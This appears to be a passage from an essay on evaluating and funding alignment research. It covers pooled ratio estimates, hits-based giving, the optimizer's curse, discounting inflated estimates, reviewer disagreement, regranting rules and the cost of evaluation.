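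An evaluator might think paper A is worth 2 to 4 times paper B, seminar series C is worth 1 to 3 times series D, and paper B is worth 0.01 to 100 times series D. The program can compute a ratio for all six pairs from these three judgements. Comparisons between a paper and a seminar series are very uncertain, as they should be, while the ratio of A to B stays between 2 and 4.

A plain list of values in one unit would lose that precision, as in the earlier example of $1 and $5. The program keeps the precision by using the same random draw for the uncertain link each time, so the link cancels whenever both items depend on it.

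The format could also combine the work of specialists. A technical researcher could compare the technical grants, a policy researcher could compare the governance grants, and somebody else could estimate the value of a grant in one group relative to a grant in the other. People who disagree only about that last estimate could still use each other's comparisons within a group. But every comparison between the groups would depend on it, so a funder should ask several people for it.

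A simple ratio still fails when an item may be worthless or harmful. A fuller version returns a joint distribution of both items' values, which keeps their signs. The function could also accept sets of items and assign two papers with nearly the same method a combined value below the sum of their separate values. Each extension requires more programming and more judgements from the evaluators.

Relative value functions preserve what evaluators know, but they can't make a hasty comparison accurate. After the grants experiment, Sempere similarly thought that ratios might remain a promising format for results even if asking people quick ratio questions was not a promising way to get estimates.

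### What the 2022 estimates can support

If six evaluators make independent errors of one order of magnitude, the 95% margin of error on their combined ratio between two items is a factor of about 14 in either direction. If the errors are correlated at 0.3, the margin is a factor of about 60. Gaps larger than that are probably real, and the first experiment contains several of them. The six scales together support ranking Shannon's paper above the Goodhart paper in value, and the Goodhart paper above a forum comment about setting up a charity.

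The size of such a gap is much less certain than its direction. Moss's pooled model gives a 95% interval for Shannon's paper of 44 to 10,740 times the value of the Goodhart paper. A second version, which lets a rater's opinions about different documents be correlated, gives 68 to 9,602. Moss suspected that the model misjudged the uncertainty, partly because it assumes that all documents are equally hard to value. Both versions also triggered a software warning of a degenerate fit, which often happens when there are too few data for the number of quantities in a model. The intervals support placing Shannon's paper in a higher tier, but not a figure such as "700 times as valuable".

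Within a tier, it's doubtful even which of two items is worth more. Leech and Sevilla disagree about this for the Global Priorities Institute's agenda and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and four more opinions can't settle a disagreement like theirs with any confidence. Similarly, the participants' final estimates for the nine grants are evidence that this group considered the Oxford grant one of the best, but they don't establish whether it was worth twice or twenty times as much as the next grant.

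These data therefore can't provide the shared unit of research value that Sempere originally wanted, and they are a weak guide for choosing between similar proposals. If six evaluators' combined estimates put one grant at three times the value of another, the higher-rated grant has about a 74% chance of being better if their errors are independent, and about 63% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both figures rely on the table's assumptions for similar grants.

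## What does this disagreement mean for hits-based giving?

A funder who often picks the worse of two similar grants can still do a great deal of good if one of its other grants succeeds enormously. In hits-based giving, a funder deliberately backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky made the case for this strategy in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

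### The argument in three premises

Karnofsky starts from expected value. He considers a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. This makes him neutral between safe and risky grants. His preference for risky ones depends on three further premises:

1. Outcomes are heavy-tailed, so a small number of successes account for a large share of the total impact.
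2. A funder can recognise some of the likely outliers in advance.
3. A funder can afford many failures.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Philanthropists don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, and Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He based the first premise partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He admitted that survivorship bias might have skewed his examples, but he thought these funders would have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists in their fields even before the gifts.

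The second premise is the weakest. Karnofsky himself wrote that hits are probably hard to predict, although he believed that some risky projects are much more promising than others.

Coefficient Giving's current explainer, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the argument but is more cautious. The funder expects many grants to do about as well as predicted and a few successes to provide a disproportionate share of the good. The explainer adds that the funder suspects its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to prefer safer grants.

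One of its examples partly supports the second premise. In 2017 the funder began supporting David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The method was unproven, but Baker was already a leader in his field, and the explainer reports that past performance predicts future results. The explainer also lists bets that haven't succeeded, including gene-drive research that hasn't yet saved anyone from malaria and a campaign for pandemic funding that mostly failed.

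A list of examples can't show how often such bets succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Finding the answer could take a long time. If one grant in 100 is a hit, a funder who makes 100 grants has a 37% chance of getting no hits, so a long run of failures is compatible with both a sound strategy and a bad one.

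### What heavy tails support on their own

*Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* gives an example in which one of ten projects does 100 units of good per dollar and the other nine do one unit per dollar. A funder with $10 and no idea which project is best can give each $1 and achieve 109 units. Giving all $10 to a project chosen at random also achieves 109 units in expectation, but nine times out of ten it achieves only 10.

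The first premise therefore supports funding broadly. Spreading the money produces the same average impact with less risk of missing the outlier. It does even better if a project's first $100,000 achieves more than its tenth, as it usually does. But the funder may need to make many grants. If one proposal in 100 is a hit, ten grants have only a 10% chance of including one, while 300 grants have a 95% chance.

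Funding broadly also makes sense only if the average proposal is worth its cost. Anyone who buys every lottery ticket loses money, even though lottery winnings are heavy-tailed.

Concentrating the money requires the second premise. If outcomes vary by one order of magnitude and forecasts correlate with them at 0.3, the top tenth of projects by forecast will produce 28% of the value, or 2.8 times the average per project. So funders have good reason to be selective even if their foresight is poor. But projects outside the top tenth still produce 72% of the value, and most of the advantage disappears if the correlation is as low as it was for accepted NeurIPS papers. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment grants.

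Companies face a similar choice when they test product changes on some of their users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues found in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) that a few large, precise experiments are best when the tails aren't too fat, and a "lean" strategy is best when they are very fat. According to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), the lean strategy divides the test users equally among all the ideas, even though this makes each test imprecise. With light tails and few users, the company should put everyone into a single test.

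A funder can copy the lean strategy by making many small grants and expanding the ones that go well. Coefficient Giving did something like this with the movement to allow more housing construction, increasing its support after the early activists proved more credible than it had expected.

A company testing a product measures the average behaviour of many users, so its errors have thin tails and a huge success stands out even in a small test. Evaluators of research, however, can be wrong by a factor of 100, so an apparent huge success may be only a huge error. Funders of alignment research also have to wait years for results that a company may see within weeks.

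### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

If an evaluator estimates the value of 30 equally good proposals and her errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the proposal she rates highest will typically look about 100 times as valuable as it is. This happens even if she doesn't tend to overrate proposals in general, because the ones she overrates most end up at the top of her list.

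Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. For options of equal value, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with 30. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models are too optimistic, and a funder should expect its estimates to be too high for the grants it selects, even if its models are unbiased.

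Real differences in value between options reduce how much an evaluator overestimates her choice, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found substantially larger overestimates. Suppose there are three grants, each ten times as valuable as the next, and the evaluator makes errors of one order of magnitude. By the corrected figures, she will choose the best grant 73% of the time and overestimate her choice by 0.54 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 3.5. The original figure for the overestimate was 0.22 orders, a factor of 1.7.

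In this example, the evaluator usually makes the right choice but is too optimistic about it. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also explains that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and not necessarily in the decision. The inflation does no harm if a funder is only choosing the best of several equally well-studied proposals. It does matter if the funder compares the winner with a fixed minimum, such as Coefficient Giving's "bar for impact", or if some estimates are more reliable than others.

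### How much should a funder discount a high estimate?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have believed about such a proposal before anyone evaluated it. If true values and errors are both lognormal, the funder divides the estimate by the value of a typical grant, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.2, an estimate of 100 times the typical grant's value shrinks from two orders of magnitude above typical to 0.4, a factor of about 2.5.

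The table applies this to the similar grants from the discussion of averaging. Their true values vary by half an order of magnitude, while each evaluator's errors vary by a full order of magnitude. In every row, the estimate is 100 times the value of a typical (median) grant.

| Source of the estimate | Reliability | Median after discounting | Expected value | Chance that the grant is worth at least 10 times a typical one |
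|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 0.20 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 9% |
| Average of six, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.38 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 26% |
| Average of six, independent errors | 0.60 | 16 | 21 | 74% |

The expected value is higher than the median because the grant has a small chance of being a large outlier. Expected value is what matters for hits-based giving, but one evaluator estimates that even this is only 4.3.

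Discounting can also change which of two grants ranks higher. If six independent evaluators value grant A at 30 times a typical grant and one evaluator values grant B at 100 times, the medians shrink to 7.7 for A and 2.5 for B. A funder who compared the original estimates would choose B, which is probably the worse grant.

Estimates for speculative projects don't always need a larger discount than estimates for ordinary ones. The discount depends on how the spread of errors compares with the spread of true values, and both may be larger for speculative work. If the true values of speculative proposals vary by an order of magnitude, one evaluator's reliability rises to 0.5, and an estimate of 100 shrinks only to 10.

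The shape of the tail matters as well. Suppose that, far out in the tail, true values follow a power law, so that the share of grants worth more than *v* falls as 1/*v*^α. On a logarithmic scale, this prior falls exponentially at the rate α. Multiplying it by a bell curve of errors with standard deviation σ (in natural logarithms) gives another bell curve, whose centre lies ασ² below the estimate. The funder should therefore multiply every estimate in that part of the tail by the same factor:

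exp(−ασ²)

With α = 1.5 and errors of a factor of three (σ = 1.1), estimates are multiplied by about 0.16, so 100 becomes 16 and 10,000 becomes about 1,600. Under the lognormal prior in the table, with errors of the same size, they shrink to 11 and 124. Very large true values are much less likely under the lognormal prior than under the power law, so more of an extreme estimate is attributed to error.

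Even under a power law, poor estimates still need a large discount. If the errors have a spread of a factor of ten instead of three, the discount factor drops from 0.16 to less than one two-thousandth. The discount factor also depends on the exponent. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* fits exponents of 0.6 to education programmes, 1.02 to health programmes and 1.8 to climate policies. With a threefold spread in errors, these give discount factors of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.11. A commenter on the post warned that its method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, is generally not a valid way to estimate such exponents. For alignment research, the harsher lognormal discount seems the better default, because citations in computer science have a thinner tail than a power law.

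A funder has to guess both spreads, because it sees only the estimates. It also has to avoid discounting twice, since a careful evaluator may already have lowered a figure that seemed too good to be true. But applying no discount is a less plausible guess, because it assumes that the evaluators make no errors. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works with much stronger evidence, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for that benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

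### Is a disputed proposal a better bet?

Suppose six evaluators all value proposal A at 10 times a reference paper. Three of them value proposal B at 1 and the other three at 100. The geometric mean is 10 for both proposals, but the arithmetic mean is 10 for A and 50.5 for B. If the evaluators disagree about B because of random errors, A and B are about equally good. If they disagree because they hold different views of how AI will go, and either view could be right, B has about five times the expected value.

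In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) ran what they described as the first empirical test of whether disagreement is a good sign. They studied 227 biomedical research grants, which the American Institute of Biological Sciences had selected from 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006. A median of ten reviewers had scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). Barnett and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and by the gap between the best and worst score, then counted the citations of all the papers from each grant, adjusting for field and year.

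The average score predicted citations, but neither measure of disagreement did. The grants with the best average scores received about twice the benchmark number of citations. This is evidence against preferring disputed proposals in general, but it has little bearing on the kind of dispute that matters most for hits-based giving.

Only applications with good average scores received funding, so those with one enthusiastic supporter and many sceptics are missing from the sample. When reviewers of the funded grants disagreed, it was usually because someone had given a poor score to an application the others liked. The standard deviation of an application's scores correlated at 0.80 with its worst score but only 0.05 with its best. The study therefore provides much more evidence about lone opponents than about lone supporters.

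The statistical method also gives little weight to outliers. Barnett and colleagues analysed the logarithm of citations because the raw counts were very uneven. A third of the grants had no citations, while one had 104 times the benchmark and the next highest had 34 times. Taking logarithms is sensible for studying a typical grant, but a hits-based funder wants to know where the most cited grant came from. If disputed grants were risky bets, they should have produced both more failures and more large successes. The researchers saw no sign of this when they plotted the data, but their sample of 227 grants contained very few large successes.

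The reason for a disagreement is probably more informative than its size. Barnett and colleagues point out that a dispute over methods may mean that a study can't produce valid results, whereas a dispute over goals may mean that one reviewer sees potential the others have missed. *Disagreements in peer review* argues that there are good reasons to expect reviewers to differ, so low agreement needn't be a flaw. A funder could ask each reviewer of an alignment proposal to estimate its value if the method works and, separately, the chance that it will. If two reviewers agree on a value of 1,000 but put the chance at 1% and 20%, they have a technical question to settle. If they agree on the chance but value success at 10 and 1,000, more technical detail won't resolve their disagreement.

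### How many people have to agree?

Averaging reviewers' scores makes it hard for a disputed proposal to get funded. Suppose a panel scores proposals from 1 to 9 and funds those that average at least 7. A proposal with six scores of 7 is funded, but one with five scores of 8 and a single 1 averages 6.8 and is not. Barnett and colleagues describe this as one reviewer "sinking" an application, and mention that some panels give each member a wildcard that can "float" an application over the funding line.

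A funder can go further and divide its money among regrantors, who each have a budget and can spend it without the others' consent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, uses the S-process, a method between a panel and a group of regrantors. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how valuable each additional dollar would be, and software uses the curves to calculate how to divide the money. Finally, a funder can hold a lottery among proposals that its reviewers can't reliably rank.

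| Rule | What one strong supporter can do | What one strong opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Very little, if the others are lukewarm | Sink a proposal near the funding line |
| Wildcard | Get one proposal funded | Nothing |
| Regrantors | Fund a proposal from their own budget | Nothing |
| S-process | Secure some money, especially the first dollars | Reduce the amount, but seldom block it |
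| Lottery among close rivals | Help a proposal into the draw | Help to keep it out |

Relying on one supporter makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the funder then selects the most enthusiastic evaluator as well as the best-looking proposal. If six evaluators make errors of one order of magnitude on 30 equally good proposals, the highest of their 180 estimates will typically be about 500 times too high. Discounting the supporter's estimate by the chance that it is right isn't enough, because a supporter could still get any proposal funded by giving a high enough estimate. For example, if a supporter values a proposal at 1,000, everyone else values it at 1, and the funder requires at least 10, the proposal qualifies as long as the supporter has a 1% chance of being right.

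Limited budgets guard against exaggerated estimates better than arguing over the estimates does. A regrantor with $200,000 who gives $150,000 to one unusual project has to give up most other grants, so exaggerating the project's value gains nothing. Wildcards work in a similar way if each reviewer has only one. The S-process also makes exaggeration less useful, because an applicant's result depends on how their curve compares with the same recommender's other curves.

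Coefficient Giving doesn't require consensus to make a grant. Senior leaders formally approve grants, but they often defer to the staff who know a field best, and experienced staff can make some discretionary grants on short timelines. One grant went from proposal to approval in three days. Its reasoning has changed little since 2016, when Karnofsky argued that a compromise between many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to have an extraordinarily large upside.

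This is a reasonable way to fund ideas that most people would reject, but it depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. Karnofsky also chose not to put extremely high weight on avoiding intellectual bubbles, because people who share a funder's outlook may bring it the best ideas. He tried to limit the risk by disclosing relationships and seeking out opposing arguments. But if a programme officer's advisers are friends who think alike, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table of discounted estimates, correlated errors cut the median from 16 to 5.6, and the correlation within a close circle could well be higher than 0.3. Dividing the money among regrantors from different circles reduces this risk.

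A funder loses little by using a lottery to choose between proposals that really are close in value. Even a proposal that six evaluators together rate three times as valuable as another may have only a 63% chance of being better, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A lottery would also let the funder compare the later work of winners and losers who differed only by luck, and so learn whether its grants make a difference. It makes much less sense for proposals with very different expected values, or for any proposal that could do serious harm.

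### Outliers can be harmful

A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objected to comparing hits-based giving with prospecting for gold, since nobody can find a negative amount of gold. A venture capitalist can lose only the money they invest, because limited liability protects shareholders from having to pay for harm the company causes. But a philanthropist has to count all the harm a grant causes, and a grant could shorten the time until dangerous AI, intensify competition between AI companies or fund a dangerous experiment.

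Harmful outliers can cancel the gains from a heavy upper tail. If 100 grants include one that does 1,000 units of good, one that does 1,000 units of harm and 98 that do one unit of good each, the total is 98. Avoiding the harmful grant would raise the total to 1,098, as would adding another hit of 1,000 units.

In his essay, Karnofsky recommends considering the best and worst plausible cases for each grant. The worst case is a useful warning, but the best case is a poor substitute for expected value. A project that could do 1,000 units of good with a 1% chance of success has an expected value of 10, and one that could do 100 units with a 20% chance has an expected value of 20. Ranking them by best case puts the first project ahead, even though its expected value is lower. It also favours projects whose supporters imagine the largest benefits.

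Rules that let one person approve a grant are especially risky here. Suppose each of ten regrantors has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful proposal for a good one. If they judge independently and the applicant asks all of them, the chance that at least one approves is about 40%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, because the person most mistaken about a harmful project can enable it alone.

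Programme officer Ajeya Cotra had this problem in mind when she surveyed senior people in AI safety before Open Philanthropy's call for tests of AI agents. Her survey also covered a second call, for broader research on the real-world effects of language models. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 at least leaned positive and one leaned negative. She had tried to cover the main schools of thought, and 25 respondents rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

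Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the calls, a majority would still have been in favour, by 25 to 18. The poll was therefore a good check on whether Cotra was alone in her opinion.

It was a weaker check on whether the calls were a good idea, because she asked mainly whether their effect would be positive or negative, not how large it would be. If 25 people expect one unit of good, four expect nothing and one expects 100 units of harm, the average is 2.5 units of harm, even though 25 of the 30 expect good. She also told respondents to ignore what else the money and effort could achieve. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "positive", but thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do.

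The written answers were more useful for designing the calls. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his view depended on what the grants would pay for. He thought spending $5 million to train frontier models on a wide range of games would be bad, and projects costing under $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares had no idea whether the calls would help. He saw a good chance that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he doubted anyone had a workable plan for responding if the tests revealed dangerous capabilities. A funder could address Habryka's concern by limiting the size and type of grant, but those limits wouldn't address Soares's concern about what governments and companies would do with the results.

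A funder could therefore rely on one well-informed supporter with a limited budget when the worst plausible outcome is that the money achieves nothing. If a project could cause serious harm, the funder should also ask people outside that supporter's circle whether they object and how much harm they expect.

### When is more evaluation worth the cost?

Sempere estimated that his grants experiment took 20 to 40 hours, including his own time, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He thought that practice might reduce this to one hour per grant. He also guessed that funders connected with effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year. At the rate of his experiment, evaluating all of them would take the work of half to two full-time staff, which was less than he had expected.

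The nine grants in the experiment averaged about $460,000. Assuming an evaluator's time costs $100 an hour, the evaluation cost at most $490 per grant, or about 0.1% of the average grant. But those grants had already been made, and a funder choosing among new proposals would have to evaluate the rejected ones too. With ten applications for each grant made, the cost would rise to as much as $4,900 per grant.

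Suppose the funder supports the top-rated tenth of the similar proposals from the earlier table. It would capture about 22% of the total value of all the proposals with one evaluator, and about 28% with six evaluators whose errors are correlated at 0.3. Each grant would therefore be worth 27% more on average. The extra evaluation costs $4,900 per grant, so it pays for itself if the grants are larger than about $18,000. For a $5,000 grant to a student, the funder would do better to decide quickly and use the savings to make more grants.

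This calculation covers only quick estimates. Each participant in the experiment spent roughly 13 to 33 minutes per grant, including discussion, which isn't enough time to find out whether a report changed a company's policy or whether a student had another offer of funding. That could take days, and no funder has time to do it for every application.

The case for a longer investigation depends on its accuracy as well as on how heavy the tail is. In the earlier example of ten projects, one of which does 100 times as much good per dollar as the others, a funder with $10 achieves 109 units by spreading the money evenly. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* points out that the funder could spend $8 to learn which project is best, give it the remaining $2 and achieve 200 units. This assumes that the investigation always finds the best project. An $8 investigation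 has to be right at least 54% of the time to beat spreading the money. If it costs $1, being right 12% of the time is enough, which is only slightly better than the 10% expected from picking at random. Evaluation can therefore be worthwhile even when it is inaccurate, provided it is cheap. Expensive evaluation has to be accurate, and nobody has yet shown that long investigations of alignment research are.

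A funder can make quick estimates of every proposal and investigate only a few in depth. Proposals near the funding line are good candidates for investigation, because a modest change in the estimate could reverse the decision. The highest-rated proposals are also good candidates if the funder is considering a very large grant, because their estimates are the most likely to be inflated. A proposal doesn't need an investigation if the findings wouldn't change how much money it gets, however much the evaluators disagree about its value.
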